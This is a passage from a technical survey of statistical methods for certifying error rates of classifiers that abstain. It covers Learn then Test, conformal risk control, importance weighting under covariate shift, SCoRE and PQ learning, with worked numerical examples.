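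The gap may do little harm in practice. In Brom and Weigang's main comparison, SGR missed its target in at most 0.4% of draws, when 5% was allowed. Researchers still use SGR. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the same search and correction to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

### Learn then Test

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold $t_j$, the hypothesis is that the risk exceeds the target, $R(t_j)>\lambda$. If the classifier accepts $n_j$ calibration inputs and gets $k_j$ wrong, the $p$-value is $F(k_j;n_j,\lambda)$, the same quantity as before. They certify the threshold if the $p$-value is small enough to reject the hypothesis.

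In the *fixed-sequence* version, engineers choose the candidates and their order before looking at the calibration data, usually from the strictest threshold to the most lenient. They test each one at the full $\delta$ and stop at the first failure. Here is an invented example with a 5% target and $\delta=0.05$:

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | $p$-value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 70 | 0 | 0.028 | certified |
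| 0.90 | 110 | 1 | 0.024 | certified |
| 0.85 | 150 | 2 | 0.018 | certified |
| 0.80 | 190 | 5 | 0.083 | failed, so testing stops |
| 0.75 | 240 | 6 | 0.042 | not tested |

The classifier uses 0.85. A Bonferroni correction over the five candidates would require a $p$-value of 0.01 and would certify none of them.

No correction is necessary because the procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if it certifies the first threshold in the sequence whose true risk exceeds the target. The position of that threshold is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the calibration data, so the exact test certifies it with probability at most $\delta$. The labels affect only where testing stops, whereas in SGR they affect which thresholds are tested. The argument holds even if risk rises and falls along the sequence.

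In the example, 0.75 would pass on its own, but that isn't enough to justify using it. Brom and Weigang studied a rule that keeps the lowest passing threshold, wherever it lies, using a slightly more lenient bound. With the exact bound, the rule's failure probability is at most $\delta$ plus the probability that the two ways of searching disagree. The following results are for Jev, a commercial model, and two versions of Laya, a model with public weights. Each cell gives average coverage, then the share of calibration sets for which the threshold missed its target.

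| Rule | Jev, 1% target | Fine-tuned Laya, 1% target | English Laya, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured risk just meets target | 84.8%; 38.6% | 95.3%; 40.8% | 83.1%; 49.7% |
| Lowest threshold that passes | 40.0%; 1.4% | 87.9%; 2.0% | 75.0%; 3.7% |
| Learn then Test | 33.8%; 1.4% | 85.1%; 1.9% | 47.1%; 2.3% |
| SGR | 15.6%; 0.2% | 77.6%; 0.2% | 69.4%; 0.3% |

Requiring a guarantee lowers the fine-tuned Laya's coverage by about ten percentage points and removes more than half of Jev's answers. SGR does better than Learn then Test in the last column, perhaps because its binary search can recover from an unlucky failure that would end Learn then Test's fixed sequence. Brom and Weigang used observed scores as candidate thresholds, as many practitioners do, so Learn then Test's guarantee holds only approximately in this experiment.

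A fixed sequence can also fail at its first threshold. If the strictest threshold accepts 30 inputs and all the answers are right, the $p$-value for a 5% error target is still 0.21, so testing stops before it reaches any threshold with enough data. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) rejected the fixed-sequence method for this reason. Balaji instead uses training data to choose all the thresholds and starts the sequence at one that should accept enough inputs to pass. He tested this on seven language models' solutions to school mathematics problems, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model and $\delta=0.1$. When the target was three quarters of the model's overall error rate, average coverage was 16%, compared with 5% under a Bonferroni correction.

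### What the failure probability leaves out

A procedure that rarely issues a certificate can have a low failure probability even if many of the certificates it issues are false. If it issues one with probability $P$, the chance that an issued certificate is false can be as high as $\delta/P$, or 1 if $P$ is smaller than $\delta$. In one of Balaji's simulations, the Bonferroni method issued a certificate for 0.4% of calibration sets, and 69% of those certificates were false. The overall failure rate was at most 0.3% in every simulation, below the permitted 10%.

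When a certificate was false, the true risk was usually only slightly above the target. In settings with enough failures to measure, it was typically 4% to 12% higher in relative terms, such as 5.2% to 5.6% for a 5% target. Operators should still know how often the procedure was likely to issue a certificate, as well as $\delta$. Averaging can hide the problem if an empty set of answers is counted as having no errors. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, avoids this by returning "not certified" and reporting the error rate as undefined.

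### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control gives a different kind of guarantee. Suppose every input has a loss $L(t)$ between 0 and 1 that never increases as the threshold $t$ rises. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{1}{m+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}L_i(t)+1\right)\le\lambda$$

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next input. The expected loss on that input is then at most $\lambda$, averaged over the input and the calibration set.

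This works for silent errors as a share of all inputs, because raising the threshold can only remove them. Selective risk is harder to control because raising the threshold also reduces the number of answers in the denominator, so the risk can rise, as it did in the table of ten vehicle patches. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) writes selective risk as an average by using a loss of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and $\lambda$ for a refusal. The average loss is at most $\lambda$ exactly when selective risk is at most $\lambda$. But the standard guarantee does not apply, because a higher threshold can turn a correct answer into a refusal and raise the loss from 0 to $\lambda$.

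The failure can be severe. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) analyse an artificial case in which losses are independent across thresholds and every threshold except the strictest has the same average loss, $p$, which exceeds the target. The more of these unsafe thresholds there are, the more likely it is that at least one looks safe by luck. With a 5% target, $p=7\%$, 100 calibration inputs and 20 unsafe thresholds, the method picks an unsafe threshold 97% of the time, and the expected loss is 6.8%. The problem is smaller with real thresholds because neighbouring ones accept mostly the same inputs and so have similar losses.

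Aldirawi and colleagues proved that, for $G$ fixed thresholds, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2G)}{2m}}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2m\ln(2G)}}$$

provided that the strictest threshold meets the target. Aiming for $\lambda-D$ restores the guarantee, if the strictest threshold meets that lower target as well. For 100 thresholds, $D$ is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration inputs and 1.8 with 10,000, so a 5% target is out of reach with the smaller set. They also showed that, in the worst case, the excess really does shrink no faster than $\sqrt{\ln G/m}$.

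Angelopoulos instead uses stability, which measures how much the loss would change if one calibration input were left out. When the ranking is good, the chosen threshold hardly moves, and the correction is small. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% risk target, the estimated correction was 0.6 percentage points, and applying it raised accuracy from slightly below 90% to slightly above. Learn then Test was more conservative, and its coverage varied more. The correction is estimated by resampling the calibration data, and the paper does not prove that this estimate is reliable. Because the loss is averaged over all inputs, any excess must also be divided by coverage to give the excess in selective risk. At 50% coverage, an excess of 0.6 points in the loss allows an excess of 1.2 points in selective risk. The paper's stated accuracy bound omits this division.

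The choice between the two kinds of guarantee matters most to someone who calibrates only once. An average risk of 5% can mean that half of all calibration sets lead to a 3% risk and the other half to 7%, at equal coverage. Learn then Test with $\delta=0.05$ keeps the risk at or below 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets, but does not limit the risk for the rest.

Conformal selection controls another average, the expected share of errors among the inputs accepted from a new batch. It compares new scores with those of wrong calibration predictions, so it needs many calibration errors. Balaji shows that with 25 such errors and a 10% target, it must accept either at least 38.5% of the batch or none of it. The method is therefore harder to use with a more accurate classifier, which makes fewer errors.

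Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels for each input and usually guarantees *interval coverage*, the share of inputs whose set contains the correct label, which differs from all of the quantities above. Suppose a system answers only when the set has a single label. Out of 1,000 inputs, 600 get single labels, of which 50 are wrong, and the other 400 get larger sets that all contain the correct label. Interval coverage meets its 95% target, but selective risk is 50/600, or 8.3%.

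### How many labels a certificate needs

Engineers can work out in advance how likely a certificate is. For a fixed threshold, let $k^*$ be the largest number of errors that still passes the exact test, and let $r$ be the true selective risk. Priye and colleagues call the chance of passing the certificate's *availability*:

$$\text{availability}=F(k^*;n,r)$$

If the target risk is 10%, the failure probability is 5% and the true risk is 5%, engineers need 179 accepted examples for an 80% chance of a certificate. With 179 examples, up to 11 errors are allowed, and the chance of staying within that limit is about 81%.

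Certifying different groups of inputs separately requires more accepted examples, because the failure probability has to be split among the groups. Each group needs 287 accepted examples when there are five groups, 450 when there are fifty, and 600 when there are 500. The number per group grows slowly, but fifty groups need 22,500 accepted examples in total, and more labels than that, since the classifier abstains on some inputs.

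The gap between the true risk and the target matters much more. For fifty groups and a 10% target, raising the true risk from 5% to 9% increases the number of accepted examples needed for certification from 450 to 13,407 per group. The gap is then one fifth as wide, and the number of examples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

Merging groups reduces the number of labels needed. When the true error rates were known, the best merger gave 15.7 percentage points more certified coverage, on average, than balancing group sizes. When Priye and colleagues estimated the rates from data, the gain fell to 0.5 points, because the optimizer chose groupings that looked good by chance. Using separate labels to choose between candidate groupings raised the gain to 6.0 points. But the merger with the most certified coverage may be useless to an operator who has to report on particular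 groups. In one experiment with spoken requests, forbidding mergers across topics reduced coverage by 17 to 25 points.

More labels also can't make up for a score that ranks predictions poorly. Balaji simulated a classifier with a 16% error rate and a target of 12%. When the score had a 76% chance of ranking a correct prediction above a wrong one, about 500 calibration inputs were enough to certify half of all answers. At 66%, even 3,000 were too few. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* suggests comparing the measured risk with the target after a failed test. If the measured risk is above the target, the classifier is probably the obstacle; if only the upper bound is above it, more labels may help.

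### The assumption behind every certificate

Every method in this section assumes that calibration and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. The exact bound also needs independent inputs. A thousand frames of one parked lorry contain much less information than a thousand different vehicles, and treating them as independent would make the bound too low. The engineers must also not change the classifier, its scores or the candidate thresholds after seeing the calibration labels. If they adjust the candidates after a failed test and retest on the same labels, the chance of a false certificate may exceed $\delta$.

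Reweighting the calibration data can relax the assumption of a single distribution for some kinds of change. Without such a correction, the exact bound no longer guarantees the risk limit when the distribution changes. Zhou and Wang showed this with six simulated groups that differed in their error rates and scores. When all six groups appeared in both the calibration and test data, thresholds certified to keep risk within 10% did so in all 100 trials. When three groups were used for calibration and the other three for testing, risk exceeded 10% in 27% of trials, although the guarantee allowed this in only 10% of trials. Average coverage was similar in the two cases, at 64% and 62%.

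The same thing happened on a smaller scale with real images. Zhou and Wang calibrated a detector of AI-generated images on pictures from four image generators and tested it on pictures from three others, with a 20% target. Certificates never failed when the calibration data lacked at most one of the three hardest generators, and always failed when it lacked all three.

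## What can be guaranteed when conditions change

Some guarantees still hold when conditions change, if the engineers know enough about the change. They may know exactly how the mix of inputs has changed, have unlabelled new inputs to estimate the change from, or know nothing about the new inputs except that the old labelling rule still applies. Each successive case requires more data or gives a weaker guarantee.

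### Reweighting the calibration data

Let $P$ be the distribution of the calibration inputs and $Q$ the distribution of the new ones. Under covariate shift, a calibration input can stand in for new inputs that look like it. If hazy patches make up 5% of the calibration data and 50% of the new images, each hazy calibration patch should count ten times. This factor is the *importance weight*:

$$w(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

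Let $S(x)$ be 1 if the classifier answers input $x$ and 0 if it abstains, and let $L$ be 1 if its label is wrong and 0 otherwise. If $r(x)$ is the probability that the label is wrong, silent errors make up this share of the new inputs:

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,S(x)\,r(x)=\sum_x P(x)\,w(x)\,S(x)\,r(x)=\mathbb{E}_P[w\,S\,L]$$

The last expression is an average over calibration inputs. The step from $Q$ to $P$ uses covariate shift, since $r(x)$ must be the same under both distributions. The same substitution gives coverage, so

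$$\phi_{\text{new}}=\mathbb{E}_P[w\,S],\qquad R_{\text{new}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P[w\,S\,L]}{\mathbb{E}_P[w\,S]}$$

As long as the classifier answers something, the selective risk is at most $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[w\,S\,(L-\lambda)\big]\le 0$$

This turns the ratio into a plain average, as Angelopoulos did without weights. A correct answer contributes $-\lambda w$, a wrong answer contributes $(1-\lambda)w$ and a refusal contributes nothing. If the weights have a known upper limit $B$, the contributions are bounded too, so standard confidence bounds for averages apply. Engineers who test several thresholds still have to split the failure probability among the tests or fix their order, as in Learn then Test.

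The correction for label-prior shift works the same way, but the weights depend on class. At the freight depot, lorries have gone from 50% of arrivals to 90%, so each calibration lorry gets a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each calibration van gets 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

### How large weights shrink the sample

Suppose the engineers have 1,000 labelled calibration patches, 950 clear and 50 hazy, but clear and hazy patches are equally common in the new images.

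| Patches | Weight | Calibration patches | Answered | Errors | Weighted answers | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.53 | 950 | 800 | 16 | 421 | 8.4 |
| Hazy | 10 | 50 | 20 | 4 | 200 | 40 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 820 | 20 | 621 | 48.4 |

Weighting lowers coverage from 82% to 62% and raises estimated selective risk from 2.4% to 7.8% (48.4/621). Four errors on hazy inputs account for more than four fifths of the weighted error total. A fifth would raise the risk estimate to 9.4%, whereas one more error on a clear input would add less than 0.1 percentage points.

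The usual measure of this loss of information is the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size for the 820 answered patches is 174. Even that is too high for estimating the error rate, because the errors are concentrated among the patches with large weights. The standard error of the 7.8% estimate is about 3 percentage points, the same as 78 equally weighted answers would give. A 10% risk cap is less than one standard error above the estimate, so these data are not enough to certify that the cap is met.

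The exact binomial bound does not apply to weighted errors, but engineers can still use it if they discard some of the data. If they keep each calibration patch with probability $w(x)/B$, the remaining patches are a random sample from the new distribution. With $B=10$, they would keep all the hazy patches and about one in 19 clear ones. That would leave about 62 answered patches with perhaps five errors, which gives a 95% upper bound on selective risk of about 16%.

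Only the weights of answered inputs matter for selective risk. If the classifier refused every hazy patch, the effective size of the answered sample would rise from 174 to 800, while the effective size of all 1,000 patches would stay at 190. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 640 simulated problems in *Certify or Refuse*. The number of labels needed for a certificate had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the measure for answered inputs, but only 0.03 with the measure for all inputs. In a second set of problems, the correlation for answered inputs was only 0.50, partly because a quarter of them needed more labels than the simulation allowed.

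### Weighted e-values

A system can also decide on each new input by comparing it with the weighted calibration errors, instead of certifying a threshold in advance. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) introduces SCoRE, a method that does this with e-values for any loss between 0 and 1. In ordinary hypothesis testing, an *e-value* is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. In SCoRE, the product of the e-value $e$ and the unknown loss $L$ on the new input must instead average at most 1, so a large $e$ is evidence that the loss is small.

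To build one, pool the $n$ calibration inputs with the new input. Given the pool, covariate shift makes the chance that input $i$ is the new one $w_i/W$, where $W$ is the sum of all $n+1$ weights. Let $A_i$ be 1 if input $i$ scores above some cut-off that depends only on the pool, and 0 otherwise. If the new input's loss were known, the e-value could be

$$e=\frac{W\,A_{\text{new}}}{\sum_j w_j L_j A_j}$$

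Averaging $L_{\text{new}}\,e$ over which input is the new one gives

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{W}\cdot\frac{W\,L_i A_i}{\sum_j w_j L_j A_j}=1$$

The system answers if $e\ge 1/\lambda$. On every input it answers, $\lambda e$ is at least 1, so the loss $L$ is no larger than $\lambda L e$, whose average is at most $\lambda$. As the new input's loss is in fact unknown, SCoRE uses the smallest e-value over all the losses it could have. The decision then reduces to counting the new input as if it were an error. With scores $s_i$, the system answers if

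$$\frac{w_{\text{new}}+\sum_{i:\,s_i\ge s_{\text{new}}} w_i L_i}{w_{\text{new}}+\sum_i w_i}\le\lambda$$

In the haze example, with a target of 5%, the system's decision on a new patch that scores exactly at the threshold depends on whether the patch is hazy. If it is clear, the left side is (0.5 + 48.4)/1,000.5, or 4.9%, and the system answers. If it is hazy, the left side is (10 + 48.4)/1,010, or 5.8%, and the system abstains. The system requires stronger evidence for kinds of input that were rare in calibration because it has fewer examples of them to learn from.

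The 5% target limits silent errors as a share of all new inputs, and selective risk can be higher. To limit errors per answer, SCoRE needs a batch of $m$ new inputs and a version of the e-values designed for batches. It finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ inputs have an e-value of $m/(\lambda k)$ or more, and answers those inputs. Each answered input $j$ then satisfies $\lambda k e_j/m\ge1$, so the average loss per answer is at most

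$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}L_j\,\frac{\lambda k e_j}{m}=\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_j L_j e_j$$

The average of the right side over calibration sets and batches is at most $\lambda$.

Both guarantees hold only on average, as in conformal risk control. Neither sets a minimum coverage, and a batch with no answers counts as zero loss.

With exact weights, the guarantee holds for any sample size. With estimated weights, Bai and Jin prove it only in the limit as the data grow, provided the estimates approach the true weights. If the weights also go through a balancing step, the guarantee holds in the limit when either the weights or a model of the expected loss is accurate.

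Their experiments with estimated weights kept the average loss close to or below its target, but the shifts were gentle. In a test on 906 drug candidates, the loss was the cost of pursuing an inactive compound, and the shift depended on molecular weight. The formula for that shift keeps the largest weight below twice the smallest. In one simulation, the largest weight could reach about six times the smallest. By comparison, the hazy patches above have 19 times the weight of the clear ones.

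### A risk cap and a coverage floor together

A system that answers almost nothing can satisfy a risk cap and still be useless. Liu and colleagues therefore study when the data are sufficient to certify that, on the new inputs, selective risk is at most $\lambda$ and coverage is at least $\omega$. Their procedure either returns a threshold with a certificate for both bounds or issues no certificate.

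The two promises, a cap on risk and a floor on coverage, may be incompatible. Suppose half the new inputs are easy, with a 2% chance of error, half are hard, with a 30% chance, and the risk cap is 10%. Easy inputs are 8 points below the cap and hard inputs are 20 points above it, so a classifier that answers every easy input can also answer hard inputs amounting to 20% of the total (50% × 8/20) before its error rate exceeds 10%. The highest possible coverage, which the paper calls the *frontier*, is therefore 70%, and no amount of data could justify a certificate with an 80% floor.

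Below the frontier, the cost of a certificate depends on the slack $s$, the distance from the floor to the frontier, and on $\kappa$, the amount by which the error rate of inputs near the frontier exceeds the cap. Here $\kappa$ is 0.2. With a floor of 60%, the slack is 0.1, and errors could rise by $\kappa s$, or 2% of all inputs, before a classifier at the floor broke the cap. As with ordinary certificates, the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of this gap. For coverage, which needs only unlabelled new inputs, the gap is $s$ itself. Leaving out constant factors and logarithms, Liu and colleagues show that the costs are

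$$n\approx\frac{\omega}{(\kappa s)^2}\ \text{ labelled old inputs},\qquad m\approx\frac{\omega}{s^2}\ \text{ unlabelled new inputs}$$

| Floor | Slack | Labelled old inputs, before constants | Unlabelled new inputs, before constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 1,500 | 60 |
| 65% | 0.05 | 6,500 | 260 |

Raising the floor by five points multiplies both required amounts by more than four. These amounts are enough, up to the omitted factors, if the engineers know the weights exactly. A procedure given only an upper limit on the weights needs at least as much. In simulations with exact slack, the number of labels grew in proportion to the slack to the power of −2.00 as the slack shrank, which matches the formula. It grew somewhat more slowly in two other families of problems.

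A second limit comes from new inputs of kinds absent from the calibration data, for which no weight exists. All the answers on such inputs might be wrong. If at most 10% of answers may be wrong and at least 60% of inputs must be answered, then at least 90% of the answers must fall on familiar kinds of input, which is at least 54% of all new inputs. If unfamiliar kinds make up more than 46%, no valid procedure can reliably issue a certificate. For an error cap $\lambda$ and an answer-rate floor $\omega$, the limit is $1-(1-\lambda)\omega$, and it is lower if the classifier also makes errors on familiar inputs. More calibration data of the same kinds would not raise the limit.

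### Why unknown weights can defeat every procedure

Liu and colleagues prove that a limit on the weights, combined with the data, is not enough for a guarantee. Their proof uses a risk cap of 50% and a coverage floor of 50%.

Suppose many of the inputs fall into small cells, arranged in pairs. In each pair, the classifier is wrong 75% of the time in one cell and 25% of the time in the other. Calibration inputs fall equally often in both cells, so the error rate for the pair is 50%. New inputs fall three times as often in one cell as in the other. The error rate over these cells rises to 62.5% if the more common cell is the harder one in every pair, and falls to 37.5% if it is the easier one.

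To find out whether the hard cells are the crowded ones, we need labelled old inputs and unlabelled new inputs in the same pair of cells. The old inputs show which cell is hard, and the new ones show which is crowded. If there are enough cells, hardly any pair contains both kinds of input, and the data look the same in the good case as in the bad one. In the bad case, no threshold meets both the error and abstention requirements, so a valid procedure must almost never issue a certificate. It therefore cannot reliably issue one in the good case either, even though the classifier could answer 75% of inputs there, well above the required minimum. Enough data would distinguish the two cases for any fixed number of cells, but for every sample size there is a finer division into cells that makes them indistinguishable.

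Garg and colleagues found that assuming covariate shift is enough to determine a classifier's accuracy on new data if both input distributions are known exactly. The impossibility result shows how much that condition matters. The result describes a worst case, at a cap that no operator would choose, and real shifts probably don't follow a classifier's mistakes at such a fine scale. But the construction uses only a modest shift, with weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so engineers have to assume something about the shift's structure, not just its size.

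### Estimating the weights by group

Liu and colleagues assume that the inputs fall into $K$ groups, fixed in advance, and that all inputs in a group have the same weight. Their procedure then works as follows:

1. Fix the groups and the candidate thresholds before looking at the data.
2. Split the labelled old inputs into two parts, and do the same with the unlabelled new inputs.
3. Using one part of each, estimate every group's weight as its share of the new inputs divided by its share of the old ones, up to the limit $B$.
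4. For each threshold, compute an allowance $\rho$ for errors in the weights of the accepted groups.
5. Using the other labelled part, compute an upper confidence bound on the average of $\hat w S(L-\lambda)$, where $\hat w$ is the estimated weight. The threshold passes if the bound is at most $-\rho$.
6. Using the other unlabelled part, compute a lower confidence bound on coverage. The threshold passes if the bound is at least $\omega$.
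7. Return the threshold with the highest coverage bound among those that pass both tests. If there is none, issue no certificate.

The total failure probability $\delta$ covers the weight estimates and every test. The proof assumes that the weights are constant within each group. If the groups are "clear" and "hazy" but the new haze is thicker than the old, the weights vary inside the hazy group and are larger for the harder patches. Measuring the error this adds requires labelled images. Liu and colleagues simulated a shift of this type, and the procedure issued false certificates. Using more groups makes the assumption more plausible, but each group's weight is then estimated from fewer inputs.

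They tested the method on 1,024 simulated settings, running each at least 1,000 times with $\delta$ set to 5%. The last column shows the number of settings in which false certificates occurred significantly more often than $\delta$ allows.

| Rule | Settings with any certificate | False certificates | Settings that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 583 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated weights, with allowance | 8 | 0 | 0 |
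| Plug-in: estimates treated as exact | 1,024 | 190,914 | 662 |
| Risk test without a coverage floor | 112 | 107,157 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 60,469 | 40 |
| Worst case over all allowed weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plug-in rule, which only checks whether the estimated risk and coverage meet their targets, issued a false certificate in about 18% of all runs. It is the natural rule to try, and its failures are the most instructive. The comparison with the next two rules is less fair, because neither was designed to guarantee both a cap on risk and a floor on coverage.

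The procedure issued no false certificates, which supports the theory, but it issued certificates in only eight of 1,024 settings, so it is of little practical use. In one setting, the version with exact weights first issued a certificate with a sample of 4,096 and issued one in every run with 16,384. The version with estimated weights needed samples of 524,288 and 1,048,576 to do the same. The two versions also differ in other details, so weight estimation may not explain the whole gap. With about a million inputs, the procedure issued a certificate in every run with four groups, in 72% of runs with eight, and in none with sixteen or more.

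Liu and colleagues proved that the extra data are sufficient but not that they are necessary, so a better method may exist. Replacing the risk test with one based on e-values, in the style of SCoRE, made almost no difference. The new test certified ten settings, whereas the original certified nine with the same number of runs.

They also tried the procedure on language models that answer questions about a passage. The calibration questions came from SQuAD, whose passages are from Wikipedia, and the new ones from NewsQA, whose passages are news articles. The target was an error rate of at most 10% at a coverage of at least 60%. For both Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the procedure issued no certificate in any of 1,000 runs. This was correct, because the highest coverage at a 10% error rate, measured afterwards with the NewsQA labels, was about 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek. Even at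 a 20% error rate, DeepSeek reached only 52.5%.

The plug-in rule falsely certified Llama in 99.9% of runs, with an actual selective risk of 27.8%, and falsely certified DeepSeek in only one run. The experiment is good evidence against trusting point estimates. It is weaker evidence that the formal procedure can detect an impossible target, because a procedure that hardly ever issues certificates would have withheld them here anyway.

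### Guarantees for arbitrary new inputs

All of these methods need the calibration data to contain the kinds of input that will appear later. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops that requirement. The new inputs can come from any distribution, even one an adversary designs, but there can be only two labels, and the correct label must follow a fixed rule $f$ from a known, limited class.

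The learner receives $n$ labelled inputs from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It outputs a classifier $h$ and the set of inputs on which to answer. *PQ learning* means that, for any $P$, $Q$ and $f$ in the class, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$P(\text{abstain})+Q(\text{answer and err})\le\varepsilon$$

The definition limits refusals on old inputs and errors on new ones. It sets no limit on refusals on new inputs, and no such limit could hold in every case. If the old inputs are all the same and the new ones are all different from them, a learner may have to refuse every new input to avoid errors.

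Unlabelled new inputs are essential because some attacks use images that look normal individually and can be detected only by their unusual number. Any imperfect classifier makes some mistake with high confidence, and an adversary who finds it can submit the same image thousands of times. Goldwasser and colleagues did this with handwritten letters, adding nearly invisible changes to each copy. SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to abstain, coped well when half the test letters were upper-case instead of lower-case, but failed on the repeated images.

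### Rejectron on a line

The algorithm, called Rejectron, looks for other rules that explain the training data equally well but disagree with the classifier on many new inputs:

1. Choose a rule $h$ from the class that labels every training input correctly.
2. Among the other rules that also do so, find the one, $c$, that disagrees with $h$ on the most new inputs that are still accepted.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, refuse every input on which $c$ and $h$ differ, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

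Suppose a vehicle is a van exactly when its length lies in some unknown interval. The training data contain vans of 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8 metres, and other vehicles of 3.9, 4.2, 7.0 and 8.1 metres. Let $h$ be the interval from 5.0 to 5.8. Given these data, the true interval could start anywhere between 4.2 and 5.0 metres and end anywhere between 5.8 and 7.0 metres.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 10% and 20 unlabelled vehicles arrive, three in the lower gap and six in the upper one. A wider interval that contains all nine still fits the training data and disagrees with $h$ on 45% of the new vehicles. Rejectron therefore refuses the lengths on which the two intervals differ. On the other 11 vehicles, every interval that fits the training data gives the same label as $h$, so the algorithm stops. It has refused 45% of the vehicles and makes no errors on the rest.

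The outcome is quite different if the training data contain only the four vehicles that are not vans. Let $h$ answer "not a van" for every length. The true interval could then lie in any gap between training lengths, or beyond either end. Suppose 12 of the 20 new vehicles are between 4.2 and 7.0 metres, four are above 8.1, three are between 7.0 and 8.1, and one is between 3.9 and 4.2. Rejectron refuses the first three groups in turn, because each contains more than 10% of the new vehicles. It stops with one vehicle left, so silent errors make up at most 5% of all inputs. But the classifier has refused 19 of the 20 vehicles, and if the remaining one is a van, its selective risk is 100%.

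The error limit holds because the true rule $f$ is one of the candidates in step 2. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, $f$ would disagree with it on all of those, and the algorithm would not stop. Each round refuses more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The algorithm never refuses a training input, because every candidate agrees with $h$ there. If the class of rules is limited enough, the algorithm will therefore refuse few future inputs from the old distribution.

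### What PQ learning promises in numbers

The measure of how limited a class is, its *VC dimension* $d$, is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, since no interval can include two points and leave out a third between them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, errors on new inputs are at most $2\varepsilon^*$ and refusals on old inputs at most $\varepsilon^*$, where

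$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

These limits are 26% and 13% for intervals with $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 inputs of each kind, and 3.1% and 1.5% with a million of each. If $d$ were a million, the limits would be meaningless until $n$ passed 150 million, so the theorem offers little to users of large neural networks. A sharper analysis could reduce the constants, but the paper proves that for some classes no learner can improve on the rate $\sqrt{d/n}$. Without a shift, the error would fall much faster, roughly as $d/n$.

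Refusals on new inputs have a limit only if the two distributions are related:

$$Q(\text{abstain})\le P(\text{abstain})+\text{TV}(P,Q)$$

Here TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of inputs. In the haze example it is 0.45, so the abstention rate could rise by as much as 45 percentage points. If the distributions don't overlap, TV is 1 and the limit is trivial. Another limit is better when no weight is very large. If no input is more than $B$ times as common as before, the abstention rate on new inputs is at most $B$ times the rate on old ones. For the hazy camera, the rate on old inputs is at most 1.5% and $B=10$, so the rate on new inputs is at most 15%.

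PQ learning is consistent with the impossibility result for unknown weights. The pairs of cells in that construction require labels and errors that vary without limit from cell to cell, which a class with a fixed VC dimension rules out. PQ learning also does not guarantee coverage on the new inputs, and the problem was impossible because it required guarantees on both error and coverage.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method to make up for training data that leave out groups of people. Their example is a gender classifier trained mostly on photographs of light-skinned people's faces. If it refused to answer for everyone else, the refusals would themselves be harmful. The researchers recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning.

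### Noise and computing time

The assumption that some rule in the class is always right seldom holds exactly. Rejectron still works if each label has some chance below one half of being flipped at random, but it needs additional old inputs. Errors in an arbitrary pattern are harder to handle. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share $\eta$ of both old and new inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors on new inputs and refusals on old ones are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For $\eta=1\%$, this limit is 3.5%, so a small error in the best rule has a disproportionate effect on what can be guaranteed. Rejectron comes close to a limit of this order.

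Computing time is another obstacle. In step 2, Rejectron runs an ordinary fitting routine on an artificial dataset that contains every training input $n+1$ times with $h$'s label and every accepted new input once with the opposite of $h$'s label. The rule with the fewest errors on this dataset is the required $c$. Usually no rule fits such a dataset perfectly, even if the real labels contain no noise. Finding the best imperfect fit is easy for intervals but computationally hard for linear boundaries in many dimensions.

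Later work reduced this burden. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaced the fitting routine with a reliable learner, which needs to avoid errors in only one direction, such as calling another vehicle a van. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave efficient algorithms for decision trees and for regions with several linear boundaries. These algorithms require the training inputs to follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, but allow arbitrary new inputs.

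### The guarantees compared

None of these results covers conditional shift. Under such a shift, a guarantee on risk requires labels from the new conditions or an assumption about how the labels have changed.

| Assumption about the change | Data needed | Promise on risk | Promise on new coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift with exact, bounded weights | Labelled old inputs | Selective risk at most $\lambda$, with probability $1-\delta$ | None, unless tested separately |
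| Covariate shift with exact weights, using SCoRE | Labelled old inputs; a batch of new ones for errors per answer | Silent errors or errors per answer at most $\lambda$, on average | None |
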